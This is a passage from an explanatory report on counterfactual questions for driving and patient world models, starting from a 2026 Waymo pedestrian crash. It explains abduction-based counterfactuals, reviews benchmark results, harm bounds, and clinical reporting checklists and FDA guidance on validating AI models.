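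## What would have happened in this drive: counterfactuals for a single episode

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's model of human driving, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

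Whether earlier braking would have prevented a particular crash is a counterfactual question in the strict sense, because it concerns one event that has already happened. Investigators have to ask it even though they can't repeat the crash the way a robotics team repeats a test. Developers have begun to present driving world models as a way to find the answer, and Vista's developers claim their model has a "counterfactual reasoning ability". Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual way of asking these models a counterfactual question produces the answer to a different question.

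### Leaving out what happened next

The usual method is to give the model the video up to some moment and a new path for the car, then let it generate the rest. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a junction and a red car then pulls out of a side street. They ask what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The red car would still have pulled out, but the earlier frames don't show that it was about to. A model given only those frames generates a smooth, convincing video without the red car.

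Let *H* be the recording up to the moment of choice, *F⁺* the recording of what followed, *a′* the alternative action and *Y* the outcome. Let *w* stand for whatever *H* leaves open about the world, such as whether the red car is about to move. The two predictions are then:

*Direct: p(Y | H, a′) = Σ_w p(Y | w, a′) × p(w | H)*

*Counterfactual: p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = Σ_w p(Y | w, a′) × p(w | H, F⁺)*

They differ only in the last term. The direct prediction averages over every world that fits the earlier frames, while the counterfactual keeps only the worlds that also fit what happened next. Pearl's recipe for computing the counterfactual has three steps:

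1. **Abduction:** use the whole recording to infer *w*.
2. **Action:** replace the action taken with the alternative.
3. **Prediction:** run the same world forward under the new action.

Direct prediction skips the first step, which can be badly misleading after a crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cars waiting in a side street like this one pull out 10% of the time, and that when one does, a driver who brakes early still hits it 20% of the time. Direct prediction puts the risk of a crash with early braking at 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. But the investigator knows that the car pulled out, so the right figure is 20%. Because direct prediction gives the hazard that caused the crash only a 10% chance of occurring, almost any alternative action will look safe, and the driver will look more blameworthy than the evidence supports.

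### Running the same second three times

Real driving never provides the video that another action would have produced. Zhang and colleagues therefore used CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay a scene exactly. Their benchmark has 186 cases in which a vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead. They ran each case three times:

- **The recorded drive:** the car follows its original path and the event happens.
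- **The true counterfactual, *P*:** the car accelerates, slows or stops, and the event happens as before.
- **The empty reference, *U*:** the car takes the same new action as in *P*, but the event never happens.

All three runs share the first 1.5 seconds, and the models have to predict the next second. To score a prediction, an image-recognition network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and *s* measures how similar two videos are on that basis, with 1 for identical videos. The recovered fraction is

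*recovered fraction = [s(prediction, P) − s(prediction, U) + d] / 2d, where d = 1 − s(P, U)*

A prediction identical to *U* scores 0 and one identical to *P* scores 1. If *P* and *U* have a similarity of 0.90, then *d* is 0.10, and a prediction with a similarity of 0.93 to *P* and 0.95 to *U* scores (−0.02 + 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.40. This prediction is closer to *U*, the video in which nothing happened.

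Zhang and colleagues compared direct prediction with a simple method that uses the later frames. The method estimates how far away everything in those frames is, works out how the scene would have looked from the car's new position, and uses the world model to fill in only what the camera never saw. They tested two models without retraining either.

| Model (network used for scoring) | Direct prediction | With the later frames |
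|---|---|---|
| Vista (DINOv2) | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Vista (CLIP) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| DrivingWorld (DINOv2) | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| DrivingWorld (CLIP) | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The missing evidence clearly matters, but the world models contributed little to the improvement. Moving recorded pixels to the new viewpoint and pasting them over the direct prediction already gave scores of 0.65 to 0.68, and the remaining steps mainly made the video look better.

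The recovered fraction can show that a car pulled out, but not whether it was the right car. When Zhang and colleagues supplied a frame from a *different* case of the same type, the DINOv2 score hardly fell (from 0.66 to 0.62 for Vista). A second measure, which compares the images region by region, did detect the switch, with its error more than doubling, so an investigator would need both measures.

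The other road users in the benchmark follow fixed scripts, whatever the car does. That is reasonable for one second, about how long a driver takes to react. Over a longer period, a pedestrian who would have stopped on seeing the car slow down would keep walking in the reconstructed video. Zhang and colleagues say that assessing liability would require tests with road users who react. They tested both models on simulated images unlike those the models were trained on, which may have lowered the scores for direct prediction.

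### Why better prediction cannot close the gap

The driving case is relatively easy because the later frames show most of what was hidden. In many other cases, the hidden factor never becomes visible, and the outcome is the only clue to it. Using that clue requires knowing how the same hidden factor would have affected the outcome under the other action, and one cannot learn this from data on what follows each action.

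*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a small example. A hidden quantity *U* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The action taken produces the outcome *U*, while the alternative produces *U* in one version of the world and 1 − *U* in another. In both versions, each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even unlimited randomised experiments could not distinguish the versions. But if the observed outcome was 0.9, the alternative would have produced 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second.

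The paper proves that using a generative model doesn't avoid this problem. Such a model can always answer a counterfactual question by inferring which random noise would have produced the observed outcome and reusing that noise with another action. But relabeling the noise separately for each action would change the counterfactual answers without changing any of the model's ordinary predictions, so the training data can't determine which answers are right.

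In *Twin Rollouts*, Ma, Shi and Xu (2026) avoid guessing the noise by asking only about drives the model generated, for which the noise is known exactly. This could be useful for comparing generated drives, but it doesn't help with a recorded crash.

### Same predictions, no harm or a third harmed

The same ambiguity affects patient world models. Qi and Xiong (2026) consider two treatments, A and B, in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*. After either one, a patient is equally likely to be in any of three health states, and half the patients in each state later have a bad outcome, so the treatments look identical in every table a trial could produce. The number of patients A harms is the number who would have a bad outcome with A but not with B.

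The answer could be none. Half of all patients might do badly in all three states and the other half might do well in all three, in which case the choice of treatment would make no difference to anyone.

It could also be a third. Suppose that patients who reach state 1 with A would have reached state 2 with B, those in state 2 would have reached state 3, and those in state 3 would have reached state 1. Suppose too that every patient would do badly in one or two of the states and well in the rest, with all six possible patterns equally common. Take three patients who would do badly only in state 1:

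| State with A | State with B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad outcome) | 2 (good outcome) | A harms this patient |
| 2 (good outcome) | 3 (good outcome) | No difference |
| 3 (good outcome) | 1 (bad outcome) | A helps this patient |

The other five patterns split in the same way, so A harms a third of patients and helps another third. A simulator built on either account would pass the same validation against trial data. Developers often compare treatments for a simulated patient by running the simulator twice with the same random seed. Qi and Xiong point out that sharing a seed adds causal assumptions that are not in the simulator's transition probabilities. The result for a simulated patient may therefore depend on how the programmer used the random numbers.

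### Bounds, and what assumptions buy

When data cannot determine a number, they may still limit its range. If *m_A* and *m_B* are the risks of a bad outcome under the two treatments, then

*max(0, m_A − m_B) ≤ share harmed by A ≤ min(m_A, 1 − m_B)*

For Qi and Xiong's patients, this gives a range from 0 to 1/2. The three-state structure lowers the upper limit to 1/3. For any patient, at most one of the three states can lead to a different outcome from the other two. The treatments can therefore have different outcomes only for patients who would reach that state under one treatment but not the other. A third of patients reach it with A and a third with B, so outcomes can differ for at most two-thirds. Because the two treatments are equally risky overall, A harms half of the patients whose outcomes differ and helps the other half, so it harms at most a third of all patients.

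This tighter limit depends on two assumptions: that the treatment affects the outcome only through the health state, and that whatever determines a patient's state is unrelated to how the patient would respond to it. General frailty could easily violate the second. Qi and Xiong calculate what happens as the assumptions weaken. Let *δ* be the largest share of patients who would respond differently to the same state depending on their treatment, and let *ρ* be a limit on how strongly the two stages are related. In this example, the upper limit becomes

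*min(1/2, 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2)*

With both set at 0.05, it rises from 33% to 38%. Once they add up to 1/3, it is back at 50% and the assumptions no longer help. Observational data generally cannot determine either number, so someone has to defend the chosen values on medical grounds.

The practical gain may be small. On two public simulators of patient care, Qi and Xiong's method gave no tighter limits than a simpler calculation on pairs of health states.

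More information about patients can be worth more than a clever assumption. In the invented trial from the pneumonia discussion, the treatment could have been killing anywhere from none of the severe patients to 30% of them. Suppose a blood test divides these patients into two equal groups:

| Invented data | Die if treated | Die if untreated | Share killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All severe patients | 30% | 50% | 0–30% |
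| Positive test | 10% | 90% | 0–10% |
| Negative test | 50% | 10% | 40–50% |

Averaging the last two rows shows that the treatment saves between 20% and 30% of all severe patients. Without the test, a researcher could have assumed that the treatment never kills anybody and concluded that it saves exactly 20% of them. The test shows that this assumption is false. It also shows that doctors should stop treating patients who test negative, a decision that requires only the death rates with and without treatment in each group.

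### Counterfactual world models

Several papers from late 2026 propose models for questions about single episodes. Others use "counterfactual" for interventional predictions, as many developers of patient and robot models do. For example, *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares imagined futures without using any later observation. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests "counterfactual" predictions by changing an object's state and predicting the next step from that state.

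*Counterfactual World Models* does use the observed outcome, in a very simple rule. If *y* is what happened after action *a*, and *μ* is an ordinary world model's average prediction, then the estimate for action *a′* is

*estimate = y + μ(a′) − μ(a)*

Suppose a model predicts that a boat heading east will end up 10 metres east. The boat does, but it also drifts 3 metres south because of a current that nobody measured. To estimate where it would have ended up on this trip if it had headed north, we take the model's prediction of 10 metres north and add the same 3-metre southward drift, which gives 7 metres north. This is exactly right if the current would have pushed the boat equally far south on either heading.

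The rule fails when the hidden factor changes the effect of the action. Suppose the motor is worn and delivers only 60% of the power requested. A command to move 10 metres moves the boat 6 metres. For a 20-metre command, the rule gives 6 + (20 − 10) = 16 metres, but the boat would have moved 12 metres.

In experiments in four simulated environments with disturbances of the first kind, the rule explained 86% to 96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, while the same models without it explained 38% to 46%. Even a predictor that knew the simulator's exact physics, but not the observed outcome, explained only about half. When the fault scaled the command in a simulated robot hand, the rule scored about −12%, worse than always guessing the average, while the model without the rule scored about 41%. The rule also failed when a robot might or might not make contact with a block.

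According to the paper, ordinary records cannot show which situation a user is in. They can reveal some bad cases, such as when outcomes vary more after large commands than after small ones, but they cannot confirm a good one, because the *U* and 1 − *U* worlds have identical records. Confirming a good case requires knowledge of how the disturbance enters the system, a trusted simulator, or trials that try two actions while the same disturbance lasts. The rule also needs training data free of confounding. A skipper who feels the current and steers against it would bias the model's estimate of what steering does. All the evidence so far comes from simulation, and each answer covers a single step.

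*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a more ambitious model for robots that handle objects. The model infers properties such as mass and friction from what happened, then applies them to every alternative action, recomputing which objects would touch. In principle, it could handle contacts that the simpler rule cannot. It could also help someone investigating a robot's failure determine whether any other action could have prevented it.

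The paper has an evaluation plan but no results. During training, the model predicts the outcome of an alternative action, infers the physical situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. This safeguard catches some inconsistencies, but it is weaker than it looks because both the *U* and the 1 − *U* version of the world would pass. A much better test is the planned comparison with simulator runs that repeat the same situation under different actions.

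### Which decisions need this level

Choosing an action for the next case usually needs only interventional answers. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for training policies. Its method predicts how a recorded episode would have gone with other actions, and uses the comparison to separate the effect of an action from luck. The paper shows that any mechanism with the right outcome probabilities for each action gives the right training signal on average, even if it is wrong about individual episodes. The choice among these mechanisms affects only how noisy the signal is. In a simple video game, policies trained this way hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for policies trained with an ordinary world model. However, the ordinary model's results varied enormously between training runs.

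An observed outcome can still improve the next decision if its cause persists. For example, yesterday's outcome is useful evidence about a worn motor, which will still be worn tomorrow. In *Counterfactual World Models*, correcting for the last error helped a planner over the next few steps when a fault lasted, but made little difference when the disturbances were new each time.

The exception is a decision rule that limits harm to individuals. Yang and colleagues' planner does not switch to a new plan if the switch would too often make things worse in the same situation. Ordinary data don't settle how often that would happen, so the limit is only as trustworthy as the model's assumptions. A regulator who wants to cap the share of patients a drug harms, rather than the number who die, faces the same problem.

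Blame and incident analysis always need the counterfactual, and the alternative action has to be stated as precisely as in a trial protocol. Waymo's figure of 14 mph is for an attentive driver "in this same situation", which presumably means one who was also approaching at about 17 mph. A driver who had slowed to 10 mph because children were arriving at school could not have hit the child at 14 mph. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they support different conclusions about the car. With the driver approaching at 17 mph, it is reasonable to assume that the child would have run out in the same way, because only a moment passed between the child's appearance and the impact. The slower driver would have reached that spot later, and the child might already have crossed.

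Investigators cannot check either answer against the crash itself, but they can test the method on simulated crashes in which the other road users react. They replay each simulated crash with the alternative driver and compare the resulting impact speed with the one the method predicted.

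## What reporting standards and regulators ask for

Other people can judge tests like these only if developers report how they ran them and what they found. Researchers, journal editors and regulators have written several documents on what to report. They wrote them for conventional studies and prediction models rather than world models, so an invented example helps to show what the documents cover.

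Suppose a company trains a simulator on patient records from general practices. A doctor enters the details of a patient newly diagnosed with high blood pressure and selects drug A or drug B. The simulator then generates the patient's next five years. The doctor runs the simulation many times with each drug, then prescribes the one that led to fewer simulated strokes.

### TARGET: the ideal trial beside the actual study

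TARGET, the guideline for studies that emulate a target trial, is the closest fit for this use. Cashin and colleagues began with 44 candidate items drawn from a review of published emulations. Eighteen experts from six countries rated the items in an online survey. The list was narrowed down at a three-day meeting in June 2024, and 108 people tried out the draft. *JAMA* and the *BMJ* both published the final 21-item checklist in September 2025.

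Items 6 and 7 are the core of the checklist. Each has eight parts, labelled a to h. Under item 6, researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run, and under item 7 they describe how they imitated each part with the data they had. The simulator's developers might fill them in like this:

| Part | The trial they wanted (item 6) | What they did with the records (item 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a. Eligibility | Adults with new high blood pressure and no previous stroke | Two high readings and no diagnostic code for stroke |
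| b. Treatment strategies | Start A, or start B | A first prescription for A or B |
| c. Assignment | Random, and known to the patient | Classify patients by their first prescription |
| d. Follow-up | From assignment until stroke, death, loss of contact or five years | From the date of the first prescription |
| e. Outcome | Stroke confirmed by a neurologist | A hospital code for stroke |
| f. Causal contrast | Difference in five-year risk between starting A and starting B | The same difference, between patients classified by first prescription |
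| g. Assumptions | Patients who lose contact are like those who stay, given their recorded characteristics | The same, plus no unmeasured confounding |
| h. Analysis | Compare the two groups' risks | Simulate every patient with A and with B, then average the difference |

The layout makes mismatches easy to find. For example, a stroke that kills someone at home won't be recorded under a hospital code. Item 16 requires authors to discuss such differences.

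Three parts matter most for a model that answers intervention questions. Part 6f covers the estimand and reads "Describe the causal contrasts of interest, including effect measures." Part 7g requires researchers to state what they assume, "including assumptions regarding baseline confounding due to lack of randomization". Part 7h covers extra analyses that test the "sensitivity of the results to the choice of operationalizations, assumptions and analysis". Item 14 requires researchers to report the results of all these analyses, which makes it harder to publish only the reassuring ones.

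Other items cover omissions that often mislead readers. Researchers who compare a drug with "usual care" must describe what that care was. They should report effects in both relative and absolute terms where they can. If the same person enters several emulated trials, researchers should report both the number of people and the number of entries.

TARGET covers only studies that explicitly emulate a parallel-group trial and adjust for confounders recorded at the start. A simulator can answer far more questions than such a study. If a doctor could choose among five drugs every month, there would be 5¹², or about 244 million, possible treatment plans in one year. The simulator's developers could not complete a checklist for each plan, so they would have to name the few comparisons they were prepared to defend.

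A study can also satisfy every item and still be wrong. Suppose the two drugs are equally good, and on either one, 10% of patients with kidney disease have a stroke within five years, compared with 5% of other patients. Doctors prefer A for patients with kidney disease, who make up 40% of those on A and 20% of those on B. Strokes will then occur in 7% of patients on A and 6% of patients on B. If the records don't include kidney disease, the simulator will reproduce this difference as if the drugs caused it, and doctors who trust it will avoid A even though it is as good as B.

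The developers could comply with TARGET by stating that they assumed no unmeasured confounding. They could add a sensitivity analysis showing that an unrecorded condition which raises the risk by 5 percentage points, and is 20 points more common among patients on A, would explain the whole gap. Full reporting might help a kidney specialist recognise the problem, but the prediction would still be wrong. Cashin and colleagues state that TARGET is not a tool for assessing bias or quality. Under the registration item, authors need only report whether, when and where they registered their protocol, so an author who never registered one can comply by saying so.

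### Checklists for prediction models and AI tools

The developers might instead present their simulator as a prediction model. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate such models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Three related documents cover assessing bias and using AI in clinics.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Treatment received | Intended use and effect on decisions |
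|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | April 2024 | Reports on prediction models | What patients received and how researchers handled it, if relevant | Purpose and intended users |
| PROBAST+AI | March 2025 | Risk of bias in prediction models | No separate domain | Whether the model suits the reader's purpose |
| DECIDE-AI | May 2022 | Early use of AI decision support in clinics | Care during the study | Whether users followed the advice, and why not |
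| CONSORT-AI | September 2020 | Reports of randomised trials of AI tools | Care in each group | How the output contributed to decisions, and what happened to patients |

Researchers can easily satisfy the TRIPOD+AI item on treatment without solving the problem. They need only describe what they did, even if they took an approach that van Geloven and colleagues criticised. QRISK3's developers, for example, could comply by reporting that they ignored statins started during follow-up.

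Collins and colleagues say prediction models are mainly used to support clinical decisions, including whether to start treatment. But they define evaluating a model as estimating its predictive accuracy, through discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Their example of how to measure clinical utility is decision curve analysis, which adds credit for each patient the model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. Even this analysis normally uses outcomes under the care that patients received. In the pneumonia data, it would have counted an asthmatic who survived because of intensive care as someone the model was right not to flag.

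They also write that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation". That choice is sensible because the Epic model's accuracy varied so much between hospitals.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for assessing published models. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (2026), a review that used it, the tool has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The simulator's drug input counts as a predictor, so assessors can check how reliably the developers recorded it without considering why doctors chose one drug over the other. A rating of "low risk of bias" therefore means that the reported accuracy is probably trustworthy,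 but the model could still be wrong about the drugs' effects.

DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI cover what happens when people use a tool. In an early clinical study of the simulator, some doctors might keep prescribing A to patients with kidney disease against its advice. A report that followed DECIDE-AI would include these disagreements and the doctors' reasons, which could help the developers find the missing variable.

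CONSORT-AI would apply to a trial that randomised practices to have the simulator or not and then compared the number of strokes among their patients. Such a trial would give the best evidence on whether the simulator helps patients, but it might not expose the error. Drugs A and B are equally good in this example, so moving patients from one to the other would not change the number of strokes. The trial would find no difference between the practices, and readers could not tell whether the simulator was wrong about the drugs or doctors had ignored it.

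None of these documents was designed specifically for predicting outcomes under a stated treatment. The TRIPOD extensions that Collins and colleagues list were not either; they cover abstracts, clustered data, systematic reviews and study protocols. Cashin and colleagues expect TARGET to gain extensions as researchers apply the target trial framework in new settings.

### How completely researchers report

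Of the 47 emulations reviewed in *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* (2025), 38% did not specify their target trial's protocol, so readers could not properly check when follow-up began or which effect the authors meant to estimate.

In their review of emulations of named trials, Wang, Tang and colleagues found that 16 of 49 studies (33%) had used a reporting guideline, and they cite an earlier review in which the figure was 22%. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the two reviews covered different kinds of study and the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 49 runs from about 21% to 47%. TARGET came out too late to have influenced most of these studies.

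The longer history of prediction models suggests that publishing a checklist is not enough to ensure good reporting. The first TRIPOD checklist appeared in 2015, but a review of machine-learning models for cancer, *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (2021), concluded that reporting still needed to improve. Collins and colleagues cite more than a dozen reviews that found key details missing. Reporting might have been even worse without TRIPOD, so these reviews don't prove that it had no effect. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that should make it easier to compare the completeness of reporting across fields.

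Poor reporting also makes bias harder to assess. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of PROBAST as its main tool, partly because many of the studies it covered left out details that PROBAST+AI requires. A full assessment with PROBAST+AI would mostly have measured missing details rather than demonstrable bias.

Journals can do more by enforcing a checklist. *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that *PLOS Medicine* would require a completed TARGET checklist for every target trial emulation, with full compliance required after a six-month transition that ended in April 2026. Editors may decline papers that leave out essential elements. Researchers could measure the effect of enforcement by scoring emulations published in the journal before and after the change, and comparing the trend with that in journals that do not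 require the checklist.

### The FDA's framework: fix the decision before testing the model

Reporting guidelines apply mainly when researchers write up a study, whereas the FDA wants companies to settle some questions before they test a model. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

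1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and what other evidence people will use alongside it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Models with higher risk should face stricter tests. In one FDA example, a camera system checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could harm patients, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

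The other example closely resembles the pneumonia project. A drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The decision would depend on the model alone and a mistake could be fatal, so the FDA rates the risk as high.

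The company would be wise to predict the reaction rather than deaths, because going home is unlikely to cause the reaction. If it predicted deaths, participants whom nurses had watched closely and saved would look safe, as the asthmatics did. But even a perfect prediction of the reaction would not show how many participants would die at home. Suppose 1% of the "low-risk" group have the reaction. If 2% of reactions are fatal in hospital, 2 in every 10,000 of these participants would die there. If 30% are fatal at home, sending the group home would raise that to 30 in 10,000. The company could estimate the first two percentages from the earlier trials but not the third, because none of the participants in those trials went home.

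The activities the FDA lists under step 4 would not necessarily reveal this problem. They include testing on independent data, reporting measures such as AUC with confidence intervals, and describing the model's limitations, but none specifically addresses confounding or actions missing from the data. A careful reviewer could still raise the problem, because the company must explain how its test data apply to the context of use, and none of those data would come from people at home.

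The framework's origins may explain the omission. The FDA based the first three steps on V&V40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers developed for physics-based models of medical devices. A physics-based model of an artificial heart valve uses the laws of mechanics to calculate what happens when an engineer changes the valve's shape. A match with laboratory measurements of several shapes is fairly good evidence that the model will be right about another. A simulator trained on patient records has no such laws built in, so a match with past records is much weaker evidence that it will be right about a change in treatment.

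If a model falls short at step 7, the company can reduce its influence by adding other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. In the trial, a safeguard might be a nurse visit during the first 24 hours for participants sent home.

The guidance is still a draft, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, although the comment period closed in April 2025. Even the final version will contain recommendations rather than legal requirements. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency also published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which are not binding either. (Under a recent executive order, the FDA now calls AI "super intelligence", as *FDA and Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, so newer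 documents may use that name.)

The blood pressure simulator would probably fall outside this guidance, because doctors would use it to treat patients rather than to support a regulatory decision about a drug. It might count as a medical device, depending on its intended use. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to assess their risks and test them before and after they go on sale (FDA announcement, 2026).

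### What the documents would require of the simulator

The FDA's framework is a useful guide for the simulator's developers even if it does not formally apply. The table shows which documents would require them to provide evidence, or at least a statement, on each validation question.

| Validation question | Documents that cover it |
|---|---|
| Which patients, drugs, outcome and time span does the answer concern? | TARGET fully; TRIPOD+AI and the FDA draft partly |
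| How accurate are predictions for new patients under usual care? | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI, FDA draft |
| Could doctors' reasons for choosing a drug explain the predicted difference? | TARGET |
| How do doctors use the output? | DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI; FDA draft, which recommends testing the human and AI together |
| Do patients do better when doctors have the simulator? | CONSORT-AI |
| Does the model stay accurate after launch? | FDA draft |
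| Do the predictions depend on the drug at all? | None |
| Are they accurate for the drug that a patient did not get? | None |
| Does the predicted difference match randomised trials of the two drugs? | None |
| Does the difference hold in populations unlike the training data? | None |
| What would have happened to this patient on the other drug? | None |

High accuracy under usual care does little to answer the questions in the bottom half of the table. In the kidney disease example, suppose half the patients take each drug and the drug is the simulator's only input. It predicts a 7% risk of stroke with A and 6% with B, and each figure exactly matches the stroke rate among the patients who took that drug. Its mean squared error is 0.06075. A model that did not use the drug and predicted 6.5% for everybody would have an error of 0.06078, only 0.04% higher. An accuracy test would therefore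 barely distinguish the two, and the simulator would score slightly better despite being wrong about the drugs.

Developers can report more than a checklist requires. They could run an intervention-blind baseline, score the predictions for each drug with inverse probability weights, and compare the simulated difference with trial results. Future extensions of TRIPOD+AI or TARGET could make each of these a checklist item. No test on patient records can settle the question about an individual patient, so another item could require developers to give a range of possible answers and state the assumptions behind it.
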